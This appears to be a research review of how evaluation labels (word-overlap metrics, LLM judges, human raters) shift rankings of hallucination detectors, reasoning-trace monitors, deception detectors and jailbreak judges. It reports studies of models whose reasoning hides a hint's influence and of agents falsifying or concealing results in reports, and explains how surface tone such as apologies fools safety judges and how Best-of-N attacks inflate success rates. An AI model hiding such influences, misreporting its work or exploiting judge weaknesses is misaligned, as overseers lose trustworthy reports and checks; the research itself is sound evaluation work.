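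Under ROUGE-L, counting tokens beat every detector, but under the LLM judge's labels it fell well behind semantic entropy. Either EigenScore or eRank ranked first among the six detectors in five of the six settings under ROUGE-L. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and eRank's was 0.76 and 0.80, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. Length does not explain the whole ranking, since perplexity had the highest correlation for Llama (0.84) but came only fourth under ROUGE-L.

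The researchers also changed length directly by duplicating sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no new facts. On NQ-Open, AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 with one repetition and 0.964 with four. (The paper does not name the detector in this test, but the starting value matches perplexity's.)

A detector that correlates with length can still be useful, and length is a mutual bias only when the labels also penalize it. Under the judge's labels, length alone still beat three of the six detectors for Llama and four for Mistral, so wrong answers did tend to be longer in this experiment. The researchers suggest that this happens because a model adds context to keep a false answer coherent, and because one error leads to others.

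Santilli and colleagues found the same pattern in a broader comparison of eight detectors, using seven label sources, four question sets and four models of about 7 billion parameters. Baselines that counted tokens or characters were competitive under most word-overlap and embedding metrics, but ranked last when an LLM judge, Qwen2.5 72B, provided the labels. Results for negative sequence probability, perplexity and probes also varied greatly between label sources. Santilli and colleagues suggest that length bias may explain why negative sequence probability did so well in an earlier benchmark by Fadeeva and colleagues (2023).

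Length did worse under the judge here than in *The Illusion of Progress*, where it ranked in the middle. The prompts may explain some of the difference, because Santilli and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", which would leave less variation in length for a detector to use.

### Thresholds as length limits

The choice of threshold matters especially when the model is asked to answer in full sentences. With a one-word reference, a ROUGE-L F1 threshold of 0.1 accepts correct answers of up to 19 words, while 0.3 accepts up to five and 0.5 up to three. Papers on uncertainty have used thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, which in effect set different word limits. A detector whose scores track answer length benefits most when the limit falls within the model's typical range of answer lengths.

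Santilli and colleagues compared the resulting labels with human ones. For ROUGE-L F1 and SentenceBERT, which compares whole texts as vectors, agreement varied sharply with the threshold, and the best threshold differed between question sets. Some settings gave nearly every answer the same label and matched the human labels no better than chance.

ROUGE-L recall avoids the length penalty. With a threshold of 1, an answer passes if it contains every word of the reference in order. Among the metrics based on word overlap or text embeddings, it agreed best with the human raters. But it also passes an answer that lists several guesses if one of them is correct.

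*The Illusion of Progress* tested how well different metrics separated the answers that GPT-4o-mini called correct from the rest. Without example questions in the prompt, BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, did worse than ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap. ROUGE-L had an AUROC of 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral, while BERTScore had 0.769 and 0.730.

Software can also introduce errors. Ielanskyi and colleagues traced odd results for ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of neighboring words, and BLEU, a machine translation metric, to a widely used implementation. It scores an answer zero whenever the answer or the reference has fewer than two words for ROUGE-2, or fewer than four for BLEU. Most references in these question sets have one or two words, so BLEU gives zero to nearly every answer, including exact matches.

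### Choosing labels to flatter a method

Researchers use so many metrics, thresholds and judges that they could pick whichever makes a new detector look best. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much this could improve a method's ranking. For each of 14 methods, they looked for the label function and settings that improved its rank the most, then counted how often the method reached the top three across their question-answering tests. They compared this with how often it reached the top three when labels came from a baseline that averages over several LLM judges. The table shows seven of the methods. G-NLL is the negative log-probability of an answer built by taking the most likely token at each step, and TokenSAR weights each token by its importance to the meaning.

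| Method | Top-three share, baseline | Top-three share, most flattering labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Minimum token log-probability | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| G-NLL | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Answer length | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | 0.562 | 0.667 |
| TokenSAR | 0.062 | 0.062 |

If the 14 methods were ranked at random, each would reach the top three 21% of the time. Perplexity and minimum token log-probability rose from below that rate to more than twice it under flattering labels. TokenSAR was the only method that did not gain from them. The shares under flattering labels sum to 5.25 across all 14 methods, so in an average test about five methods could each have been presented as one of the top three.

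The exercise shows what selection could do, but it is not evidence that anyone has done it on purpose. Its baseline also contains no human labels, so the gain for perplexity shows how far its rank can move from its average rank under the LLM judges. Some of the labels that favor perplexity could in principle be closer to the truth than the judges' labels.

The results also conflict with *The Illusion of Progress* in one respect. Ordinary semantic entropy won in all six settings there, but under the judges' labels here it reached the top three in only an eighth of the tests, although its length-normalized version did best of all. Switching to LLM judges therefore does not by itself produce one stable winner across studies with different models, prompts and competing methods.

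### How far to trust the judge

All three studies treat LLM judges as the better label source for open-ended answers, and the human labels mostly support that choice. But the human evidence is more limited than the detector comparisons that depend on it.

For *The Illusion of Progress*, three volunteers labeled each of 200 Mistral answers to NQ-Open questions. They agreed well with one another (κ = 0.799). Agreement with their consensus was 0.723 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.142 for ROUGE-L. However, the researchers oversampled answers on which GPT-4o-mini and ROUGE-L disagreed. This helps show which one is right when they conflict, but it exaggerates how often either would be wrong on ordinary answers.

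The paper's account of this study is also inconsistent. The text describes ROUGE as having "high precision" and missing many hallucinations, but the table reports a precision of 0.401 and a recall of 0.957. The abstract and the rest of the evidence support the table, because a metric that rejects 92% of Mistral's answers will catch most of the hallucinations but also reject many correct answers. The LLM judge had the same recall and a precision of 0.736, so people accepted about a quarter of the answers it flagged in this sample.

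Santilli and colleagues drew their 450 answers at random, 150 from each of three question sets, and collected four human labels for each answer. Qwen2.5 72B and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts agree, matched the human raters best. The ranking of the detectors was also more stable under these two and ROUGE-L recall than under the other metrics. All 450 answers came from Qwen2.5 7B, which is in the same model family as the judge, Qwen2.5 72B.

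The raters were instructed to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, so their labels cannot be used to detect mistakes in the reference. Such mistakes would lead to wrong labels from people, judges and word-overlap metrics alike. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most and found obvious faults in most of them. One asks what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are types of, and its reference answer is "(Wild) at", apparently a damaged "wild cat". Another asks who became Canada's prime minister "in November last year" without giving the year.

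LLM judges are also not the closest match to human labels on every kind of text. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, compared automatic hallucination metrics with human labels on five sets of dialogues and questions. GPT-4 had the best average, 0.74, but led on only two of the five. On one set of dialogues it scored 0.77, compared with 0.83 for a small classifier trained on dialogue and 0.96 for a combination of metrics that included GPT-4. These comparisons are rough, because the researchers scored yes-or-no metrics with F1 and continuous ones with PR-AUC.

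Santilli and colleagues raise the most serious objection, which is to using a judge that shares a model with the detector, though they expect the effect to be small because judges make relatively few errors. One detector in their own comparison comes close to this situation, a probe they trained on labels from Qwen2.5 72B and then scored against labels from the same judge. The probe could score higher by learning the judge's labeling tendencies as well as the difference between right and wrong answers.

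The judges used by Ielanskyi and colleagues have a milder version of the problem. Eleven of the 16 judge configurations use Llama 3 models, which also wrote the answers in seven of the 12 combinations of model and question set that the judges labeled. Averaging over judges reduces the influence of any one model, but much less when most of the judges come from one family. But the judges see the reference answer, which should prevent many of the errors a model would make if it relied on memory.

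### Human labels on longer documents

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, built TRIVIA+, a benchmark that can be used to measure what happens when a detector resembles the judge. It contains 3,224 responses to questions about a supplied document. The documents average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. A response counts as a hallucination if it contains any sentence that the document contradicts or does not support, even if that sentence is true.

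Up to six people labeled each sentence, and the majority vote set the final label. The task was hard. Individual annotators were about 77% accurate after training, and agreement among them was moderate (Fleiss' κ, the version of κ for more than two raters, was 0.46). To collect more hallucinations within their budget, the researchers had selected questions on which one model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1. Even so, annotators judged about 65% of the responses faithful to the document.

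Chen and colleagues then scored four detectors against these labels and against labels from an LLM judge, which agreed with the human labels 74.9% of the time. Two of the detectors use modified versions of the judge's prompt, one with three examples of past mistakes added and the other rewritten by an optimization tool. The third, SelfCheckGPT, generates three more responses and measures how consistent the original is with them. The fourth is a Mistral 7B model trained on human labels.

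| Detector | Accuracy, judge labels | Accuracy, human labels | F1, judge labels | F1, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prompt with examples | 0.930 | 0.738 | 0.929 | 0.692 |
| Judge prompt, optimized | 0.913 | 0.718 | 0.912 | 0.670 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.747 | 0.757 | 0.763 | 0.675 |
| Trained Mistral 7B | 0.685 | 0.727 | 0.708 | 0.663 |

The prompt with examples was 18.3 points more accurate than SelfCheckGPT under the judge's labels but 1.9 points less accurate under human labels. The judge and the two detectors built on its prompt appear to use the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the detectors' high scores under the judge's labels largely show that the model gives consistent answers to similar prompts. SelfCheckGPT also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet but gained no such advantage, perhaps because it compares responses with one another instead of applying the judge's prompt.

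The choice of labels changes which method ranks first by accuracy, but not by F1. The prompt with examples has the highest F1 under both label sources, although its lead over SelfCheckGPT shrinks from 16.6 points with the judge's labels to 1.7 with human labels. The researchers also chose the cutoffs for SelfCheckGPT and the trained model on the test data, which inflates their scores. The human labels therefore do not establish that SelfCheckGPT is better.

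The same experiment shows that random errors do not always preserve a ranking. Chen and colleagues flipped 15% of the human labels at random, which should lower an accuracy *A* to about 0.7*A* + 0.15. For the prompt with examples, the formula gives 0.667, close to the measured 0.656. For SelfCheckGPT, it gives 0.680, but the measured accuracy was 0.578, which moved the method from first place to last. The cutoff is the likely reason, because the researchers chose it to maximize F1 on the test labels. If they reset it for the noisy labels, SelfCheckGPT's yes-or-no decisions changed along with the labels. AUROC uses no cutoff, so it would avoid this particular problem.

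In all of these studies, both the models that wrote the answers and the judges date from 2024 or earlier. The effect of length on ROUGE-L follows from how the score is calculated, so it applies to any model that answers in sentences. However, the strong performance of semantic entropy and the tendency of wrong answers to be longer were observed in mostly small models from that period. Some detectors are harder to test on newer models. EigenScore and eRank need a model's internal vectors, so outside researchers can generally run them only on models with public weights.

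## Judges that apply different definitions to the same behavior

Some disagreements between label sources come from errors, as when ROUGE-L marks "The capital of France is Paris" as incorrect. Others arise because the sources use different definitions, and both may be correct. More accurate judges would not remove these disagreements. The right choice of labels depends on what the oversight method is for.

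### Whether written reasoning admits a hint

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers hope to monitor this text for signs of bad behavior. Monitoring works only if the reasoning reveals what influenced the answer. To test this, researchers give a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its written reasoning, called a trace, acknowledges the hint.

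Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 traces in which a hint had changed the answer, from 12 models with public weights. The hints were of five kinds. For example, a sycophancy hint gives someone's opinion, such as a professor's, and a consistency hint tells the model that it chose the option earlier. Three classifiers then labeled every trace:

- A set of 38 search patterns looked for phrases such as "the professor suggested". It found that 74.4% of traces acknowledged the hint.
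- A pipeline used the same patterns, then sent the unmatched traces to three LLM judges, who decided by majority vote. Its figure was 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace presented the hint as a reason for the answer. Its figure was 69.7%.

The two definitions can give the same trace different labels. Suppose a model answers B, then sees a professor's hint toward C and writes, "The professor suggests C. Working through it myself, the second step releases heat, so the answer is C." The trace mentions the hint, so it satisfies the search patterns. But the model presents the answer as its own work, so a judge looking for dependence on the hint would label the hint unacknowledged. "I leaned toward B, but the professor probably knows better" would satisfy both definitions.

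Young considers both readings defensible. For a reviewer who only needs to find out that a hint was present, it is enough that the trace mentions the hint. A reviewer who relies on the trace to explain the decision needs it to show that the answer depended on the hint, because the model in the example chose C only after it saw the hint.

The table compares the pipeline with Sonnet for each kind of hint. The middle columns count traces in which only one of them found an acknowledgment.

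| Hint | Pipeline | Sonnet | Pipeline only | Sonnet only | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| Unethical | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |
| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |

When Sonnet and the pipeline disagreed on sycophancy hints, it was almost always because the pipeline accepted a trace that Sonnet rejected. The pipeline accepted 1,095 of the 1,097 traces that Sonnet accepted, so almost every trace that met the stricter definition also met the looser one. κ is only 0.06, close to chance agreement, because the pipeline accepted nearly every trace.

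The difference between mentioning a hint and depending on it does not explain the whole table. Sonnet was the more lenient of the two on metadata hints, which place the answer in data attached to the question. In one of Young's examples, a trace says that option D best fits "the expected format". Sonnet took the phrase as an indirect reference to the hint, although the trace contains none of the search terms.

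The choice of classifier also changes which hints models seem least likely to acknowledge. Sycophancy hints have the highest acknowledgment rate of the five hint types under the pipeline and the second lowest under Sonnet. The companion study, Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), reports Sonnet's rates in its abstract and lists consistency and sycophancy hints as the least acknowledged. Under the pipeline's labels, metadata hints would have the lowest rate.

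### From ranking models to ranking monitors

The ranking of the models also changes with the classifier. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under the pipeline, with 98.9%, and seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.67, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. With only 12 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90. By the published rates, the classifiers put 15 of the 66 pairs of models in opposite orders, which gives a Kendall's τ of 0.55.

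Young observes that the search patterns, the cheapest classifier, come closer to Sonnet's overall rate than the pipeline does. Their ranking of the models, however, is much closer to the pipeline's: they reverse two of the 66 pairs relative to the pipeline and 17 relative to Sonnet. Two label sources with similar totals can therefore still disagree about the order. (The search-pattern results need some caution. The paper's rates by kind of hint average to 81.9%, which conflicts with the 74.4% it reports overall. The pipeline and Sonnet figures have no such conflict.)

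The study has no human labels, so it cannot show which classifier is closer to people's judgment. It also ranks models, whereas a developer choosing an oversight method would want to rank the monitors that read the traces. But its counts can show what would happen if the two classifiers were competing monitors, each flagging sycophancy traces that don't acknowledge the hint.

Sonnet labels 937 of the 2,034 traces as failing to acknowledge it, and the pipeline labels 56 that way. Only 54 traces fail under both. The pipeline's AUROC is 0.53 against Sonnet's labels, and Sonnet's is 0.76 against the pipeline's, while each scores 1 against its own. A monitor built to find mentions and one built to judge dependence would each tend to score best under the labels that share its definition.

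Anyone comparing reasoning monitors therefore has to choose a definition before collecting labels that apply it. Human labels would help only if the raters used the same definition. Results should also be reported separately for each kind of hint, because a monitor's overall score depends on the mix of hints in the test, and the definition matters far more for sycophancy hints than for grader hints.

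### Whether a refusal is a hallucination

A model may reply "I don't know" instead of answering. *The Illusion of Progress* counts such refusals as hallucinations, but Valjakka and colleagues do not. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026), whose detector reads a model's internal activations, also groups explicit abstentions with correct answers in its training and test labels. *CrossHallu* (2026), a study of detectors across languages, likewise tells its judge that "expressing uncertainty is not hallucination". That judge agreed with an expert annotator on 91.1% of 180 answers (κ = 0.82), which suggests that LLM judges can apply this rule consistently.

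Counting refusals as truthful favors different detectors than counting them as hallucinations. Suppose a model says in all ten samples that it does not know who won a race. The samples share one meaning, so semantic entropy is 0, which marks the refusal as unlikely to be a hallucination. Perplexity may also be low, because refusals often use stock phrases. Detectors that give refusals low scores do better when refusals count as truthful. A detector that estimates whether the model knows the answer should give the refusal a high score, so it does better when refusals count as hallucinations. Answer length also does better under that rule if correct answers are a word or two long and refusals are full sentences.

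In a hypothetical set of 40 correct answers, 40 wrong answers and 20 refusals, a consistency detector and a knowledge detector both have an AUROC of 0.75 on the 80 answers. The consistency detector scores every refusal as safer than every answer, and the knowledge detector scores every refusal as more suspect than every answer.

| Treatment of refusals | Consistency detector | Knowledge detector |
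|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Truthful | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Left out | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Real detectors will rarely place all refusals at one extreme, and the effect also depends on how often the model refuses. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Mistral refused only two of 3,842 TriviaQA questions when the prompt had no examples, so the choice of rule would make almost no difference. With example questions in the prompt, Llama refused 924 of 4,150 SQuAD questions and answered only 18.3% correctly. Those refusals make up 27% of the answers labeled as hallucinations. Under the CHORD rule, they would make up 55% of the answers labeled truthful, and a detector could score well largely by recognizing refusals.

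Trained detectors can learn whichever rule their labels follow, while semantic entropy is not trained and so cannot adapt to the labels. This could partly explain why CHORD, a trained detector, scored higher. On Llama 3.3 70B, for example, its average AUROC was 0.830, compared with 0.721 for semantic entropy. Training cannot be the whole explanation, because four other trained detectors averaged only 0.51 to 0.52 in the same test, which used model families absent from their training.

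Whether a refusal counts as a failure should depend on how the detector is used. A detector that warns users about false statements doesn't need to flag refusals, but one that selects questions to pass to a stronger model or a person should. Researchers who want to compare detectors for both uses can label refusals separately and compute the results both ways.

### What counts as deception

Definitions of deception differ most on whether the model must know it is misleading someone. Suppose a coding agent runs its tests, accurately reports that they passed and declares the task complete, but a hidden test later fails. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) would call this a lie, because it applies the word to any claim of success on a run that fails re-grading, whether or not the agent knew of the failure. *DecepEval* (2026) would call it an ordinary error, because its definition requires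 the agent to have seen evidence contradicting its claim.

Other studies define deception by purpose or by a fixed set of facts. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as deceptive only if it misleads in service of a goal that conflicts with giving the user truthful information. Its judge, GPT-5-Nano, reads the model's reasoning as well as its answer, and does not count a deceptive plan that the model considers but rejects. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses conversations in which a system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) supplies the facts, and a deceptive response is one that contradicts them.

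A detector trained under one definition may not work under another. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained lie detectors on other datasets, including one of simple true and false statements, and found that false positives could rise to impractical levels when they applied the detectors to these conversations. The topics and format changed along with the definition, so the result does not isolate the definition's effect.

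*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) considers a broader target than strategic deception, namely any statement that the model believes to be false. Such statements are probably easier to elicit than strategic deception, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes, because training can make a model produce a false sentence that has little to do with its beliefs.

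Definitions can also differ on claims that nobody can check. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one AI agent tries to win another's approval, and a statement counts as false only if the available documents contradict it. The researchers examined 30 approvals from conversations with no false claims by this definition. In 24 of them, the second agent had played down a problem at least partly because of an assertion that no document covered. If a detector flagged these assertions as fabrications, the study's labels would count the flags as false positives, even where the detector was right.

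Only one of the deception studies here measured its judge's agreement with people. Asad and colleagues report an F1 of 0.916 between their judge and human annotators on deceptive responses. This high agreement supports the judge's use of their definition, but it does not show how the judge would perform under a definition that ignores purpose.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, give the most direct view of how results change with the definition. They put nine models under pressure in simulated everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and checked the agents' reports against records of what they had done. Deception could take three forms:

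- **Falsification** is an explicit claim that the record contradicts.
- **Concealment** omits an important fact that the agent already knew, in a report that implies completeness or should have disclosed it.
- **Equivocation** uses evasive wording about a problem that the agent had already observed.

Gemini 3.8 Flash judged each run three times. In 414 of the 424 runs it labeled deceptive, at least two votes agreed on the form of deception. These votes came from one model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

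Falsification, meaning an explicit false claim, accounts for 343 of the 414 deceptive reports. When only falsification counts as deception, GLM 5.3 FlashX moves from the fourth-highest deception rate to the second-highest. Its rate barely changes, from 14.2% to 14.0%, because nearly all of its deceptive reports were falsifications. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate falls from 16.5% to 13.0%. The two models are only a few runs apart under the narrower definition, so their order is uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest rate and Claude Opus 5 the lowest under both definitions.

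Zhang and colleagues also replayed the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. At a threshold that falsely flagged 2% of neutral turns, the falsification probe detected 56.8% of the runs labeled as falsification. For all three forms together, detection was lower, at 35.9%, and AUROC was 0.943 rather than 0.979.

Most of that drop comes from the change of detector, not the broader definition, which added only two deceptive runs to the original 37. The falsification probe caught 21 of the 37, so it would have caught at least 21 of the 39 (54%) under the broader definition. The combined detector caught 14 (36%). It raises an alarm when any of three probes crosses its threshold, which creates more chances for false alarms, so it probably needed stricter thresholds to keep the false-alarm rate at 2%.

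### Telling a difference of definition from an error

When two judges disagree mostly in one direction, they may be applying different definitions. If one definition is stricter, nearly all the disputed cases will be ones that only the looser definition accepts, as with the 883 and 2 sycophancy traces. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a paper on a hallucination detector, shows a similar pattern. Its judge, GPT-5 mini, rejected 8.5% of the answers that people had labeled correct but accepted only 0.46% of those they had labeled wrong. The rejected answers were typically right but hedged or incomplete, so the judge may have required a fuller answer than the human raters did.

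One-sided disagreement can also come from error. The mathematics checker that rejected correct answers but accepted no wrong ones was applying the right definition badly. To tell whether a judge is making errors or using a different definition, researchers can write the intended definition into its rubric and have it label the same responses again.

Valjakka and colleagues ran this test on seven LLM judges. In one prompt, they told the judge to count anything the reference did not support as a hallucination. In another, they used their human rater's definition, which covers only contradicted or false claims. The table shows how often three judges disagreed with that rater on 300 answers from Mistral 7B. Wrongly flagged answers are before the slash and missed hallucinations are after it.

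| Judge | Unsupported claims count | Only contradicted or false claims count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 144 / 0 | 40 / 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28 / 18 | 24 / 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65 / 43 | 2 / 117 |

Most of GPT-5.4's disagreements disappeared when the definition changed. The prompt with the new definition was also more structured, so Valjakka and colleagues ran a control with GPT-5-mini. Adding structure to the old definition brought no detectable improvement, and shortening the new one did not worsen results. In a separate test, removing the extra details from answers while keeping the old definition cut the rate of wrongly flagged answers from 52.9% to 23.2%. Both results suggest that the definition was the main cause.

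Claude Opus 4.7's judgments changed little, apparently because it was already judging truth under the first prompt. Two judges with identical instructions can therefore apply different definitions if the instructions are ambiguous. Llama 3 8B's judgments became strongly one-sided under the rubric that matched the human rater's definition, and it missed 117 hallucinations. It had passed a check on simple examples of the rule, so it seems to have understood the rule but failed to apply it to realistic answers.

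The disagreements that remain under a shared rubric, such as GPT-5.4's 57, are the ones to examine for errors by the judge or the human rater. For Young's sycophancy traces, the equivalent test would have Sonnet relabel them using a rubric based only on whether the trace mentions the hint. If most of the 883 disagreements disappeared, the difference in definitions would explain them.

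## Safety interventions and the judge that scores them

Safety interventions include defenses, refusal training and unlearning (training a model to lose specific knowledge). Most tests of defenses use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, and report the attack success rate. An intervention can change the style of responses as well as their content, so it can change how often the judge is wrong.

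### From refusal phrases to LLM judges

Early studies counted an attack as successful unless the response began with a stock refusal phrase, according to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026). A recent version of this keyword judge appears in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026). It labels a response as compliance if it has at least 10 characters and contains none of 30 refusal phrases. The method is free and always gives the same label to the same text. But it can count an evasive answer as compliance if the answer contains none of the listed phrases, and it counts a harmful answer as a refusal if the answer contains one.

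Other researchers reused classifiers built to detect toxic language. These also measure the wrong thing, because a response can politely provide harmful help or use toxic language without being useful. HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, has its own classifier, trained to recognize whether a response carries out a specified harmful behavior. Several newer judges prompt an LLM instead. JailbreakBench uses a single overall verdict. StrongReject scores refusals as zero and other responses on how specific and convincing they are. JADES splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the response answers each one.

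Two recent studies moved away from keyword matching after checking it. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) dropped it after it made frequent mistakes in pilot runs. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared a keyword judge and a GPT-4 judge with the majority vote of three experts on 100 responses. The published error rates imply the following counts.

| | Experts | Keyword judge | GPT-4 judge |
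|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks caught | 38 | 33 | 33 |
| Safe responses wrongly flagged | – | 33 | 3 |
| Measured attack success rate | 38% | 66% | 36% |

The two judges miss equally many successful attacks, and the whole difference between them comes from safe responses that contain no listed refusal phrase.

Mu compared six newer judges with human labels, using the same LLM for the five that need one. On 400 responses that included refusals, JADES was the most accurate (92.3%), followed by StrongReject (89.5%) and the HarmBench classifier (88.3%). On 330 harder responses with no outright refusals, JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate, but only 73 of these attacks had succeeded, so a judge that called every attack a failure would have scored 78%. About a third of the responses JailbreakBench flagged as successful attacks were failures. JADES's developers also created the first test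 set, which may have favored their definition of success, but JADES led on the second set as well.

### A reversal between two models

The choice of judge can decide which of two models looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues found an example in a 2024 paper that scored one attack on two Anthropic models, both since superseded. With a rule-based judge, the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Haiku looked safer. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, so Sonnet looked safer.

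Nearly all of the change comes from Haiku, whose rate rose by 40 points while Sonnet's fell by 4. Either one judge made very different errors on the two models, or the judges used definitions that affected the models differently. The figures alone cannot show which judge was more accurate.

In another of their examples, a phrase-matching judge gave every model an attack success rate of 0% for one attack, so the models could not be ranked. A judge that other researchers had proposed gave GPT models rates as high as 43% on the same attack.

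### Why tone changes the score

Models decline requests in different ways, and a judge may classify some styles of refusal more accurately than others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often labeled Claude 2.1's distinctive safe response as harmful, a mistake they rarely made on other models. A judge's accuracy may also depend on the length of the response. In HarmBench's tests, measured attack success fell as models were allowed to write more. Extra text at the end of a harmful answer should not normally make it safe, so Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge's error rates changed with length.

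A judge may make mostly one kind of error. In a human audit reported in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the judge labeled many refusals as compliance but few compliant responses as refusals. Such a judge overstates attack success rates, most of all for models whose refusals it often mislabels.

The opening of a response influences judges particularly strongly. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that prompted LLM judges were good at recognizing refusals but overrated empty promises, such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with nothing after it. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) studied how surface features affect safety judges. An apologetic opening alone shifted the judges' preferences by up to 98%, according to a summary in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a large audit of such judges. *Safer or Luckier?* also found that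 judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily more resistant to these features, and that larger models were not always better. Choosing a panel of judges with these weaknesses in mind reduced the problem but did not remove it.

An intervention can therefore improve its score by changing the model's tone. Suppose an intervention changes the 100 responses in the table above only by adding a stock apology to the 33 safe responses that the keyword judge had flagged. The keyword judge's attack success rate would halve, from 66% to 33%, although no response would be safer. If the intervention also added the apology to the harmful answers, the rate would fall to zero. An LLM judge would probably still flag some of the harmful answers, but Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's results suggest that the apology could affect its verdicts too.

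### The coin-flip audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tests judges on responses that attacks produce. The researchers tried 100 harmful requests from HarmBench on four open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, using five attack methods, including plain repetition of the request. A version of StrongReject trained as a classifier scored the responses, and people labeled only those it flagged as harmful.

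The researchers labeled 2,370 of the 6,642 responses themselves and hired annotators to label the other 4,272. The hired annotators had to pass a quiz on ten examples, and a check of 90 of their assignments found 95% agreement on whether a response was harmful. The scale ran from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and responses at 3 or above counted as harmful. Annotators judged whether the model was trying to comply, so instructions that would not work could still count as harmful.

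Even under this broad definition, people labeled only 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful, or 22%. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but its counts and its description of the scores both point to 22%.)

Four other judges then labeled a balanced subset of 2,746 responses, on which guessing would be right half the time. The results varied with three features of the test:

- **Attack.** One judge, JailJudge, had an AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B's responses that ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.
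- **Model.** On plain harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% accurate for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.
- **Type of harm.** Accuracy differed widely between individual requests and between broader categories. When the researchers kept only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge, average accuracy rose to 70%.

Combining the judges did not solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes. One judge's accuracy fell from 59% to 30% on responses that all the other judges had mislabeled.

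These accuracies apply to a deliberately difficult sample. People labeled only flagged responses, which excludes most of the plain refusals that judges handle easily. A judge that correctly labels 800 obvious refusals in a 1,000-response test, but only half of the other 200 responses, is 90% accurate overall. Near-chance accuracy on flagged responses is therefore compatible with the high agreement other studies report. It still matters for comparisons, because these disputed responses can determine which attack or defense looks better.

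StrongReject still did much better in Mu's results, where its published scores on the set without refusals imply that about 81% of its flags were correct, compared with 22% in the coin-flip audit. Mu used StrongReject's written rubric with a newer LLM, whereas the audit used the trained classifier, and the attacks and models also differed. A judge's accuracy in one study may therefore be a poor predictor of its accuracy in another.

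### Counting the best of many responses

The audit also found a reversal in how attacks ranked. Some attacks collect many responses to each request and count as successful if the judge flags any of them. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses has a 63% chance of making at least one such error in 100 independent responses, and a 98% chance in 392. The attack called Best-of-N collected up to 10,000 responses per request. In the case the researchers highlight, it had the highest attack success rate before they corrected for false positives and the lowest afterward.

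The correction multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of flagged responses that people considered harmful. This may be too severe for attacks that collect many flagged responses per request, because the chance that at least one is truly harmful is higher than the chance for a single response. The correction also leaves out harmful responses that the first judge missed, because nobody labeled those. The reversal shows that false positives can account for an apparent lead, but Best-of-N's true rank is uncertain.

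Success rates aren't comparable if the attacks had different numbers of tries, even with a perfect judge. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a paper that compared rates of 89% and 31%. The first attack produced 392 responses per request, one of which was selected for judging, while the second produced only one. The rule for turning many verdicts into one label has to be the same for every method.

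### Labels for requests and labels for responses

A filter on incoming messages can be tested on whether it recognizes harmful requests or on whether it recognizes attacks that succeed. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), four scores computed from a model's internal workings separated harmful requests from harmless ones with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.83, even when the harmful requests were disguised. When the label was whether an attack had succeeded, the same scores had AUROCs of 0.15 to 0.25, far below chance. One explanation is that a model tends to refuse when it recognizes harm, so the attacks that succeed are the ones with low scores.

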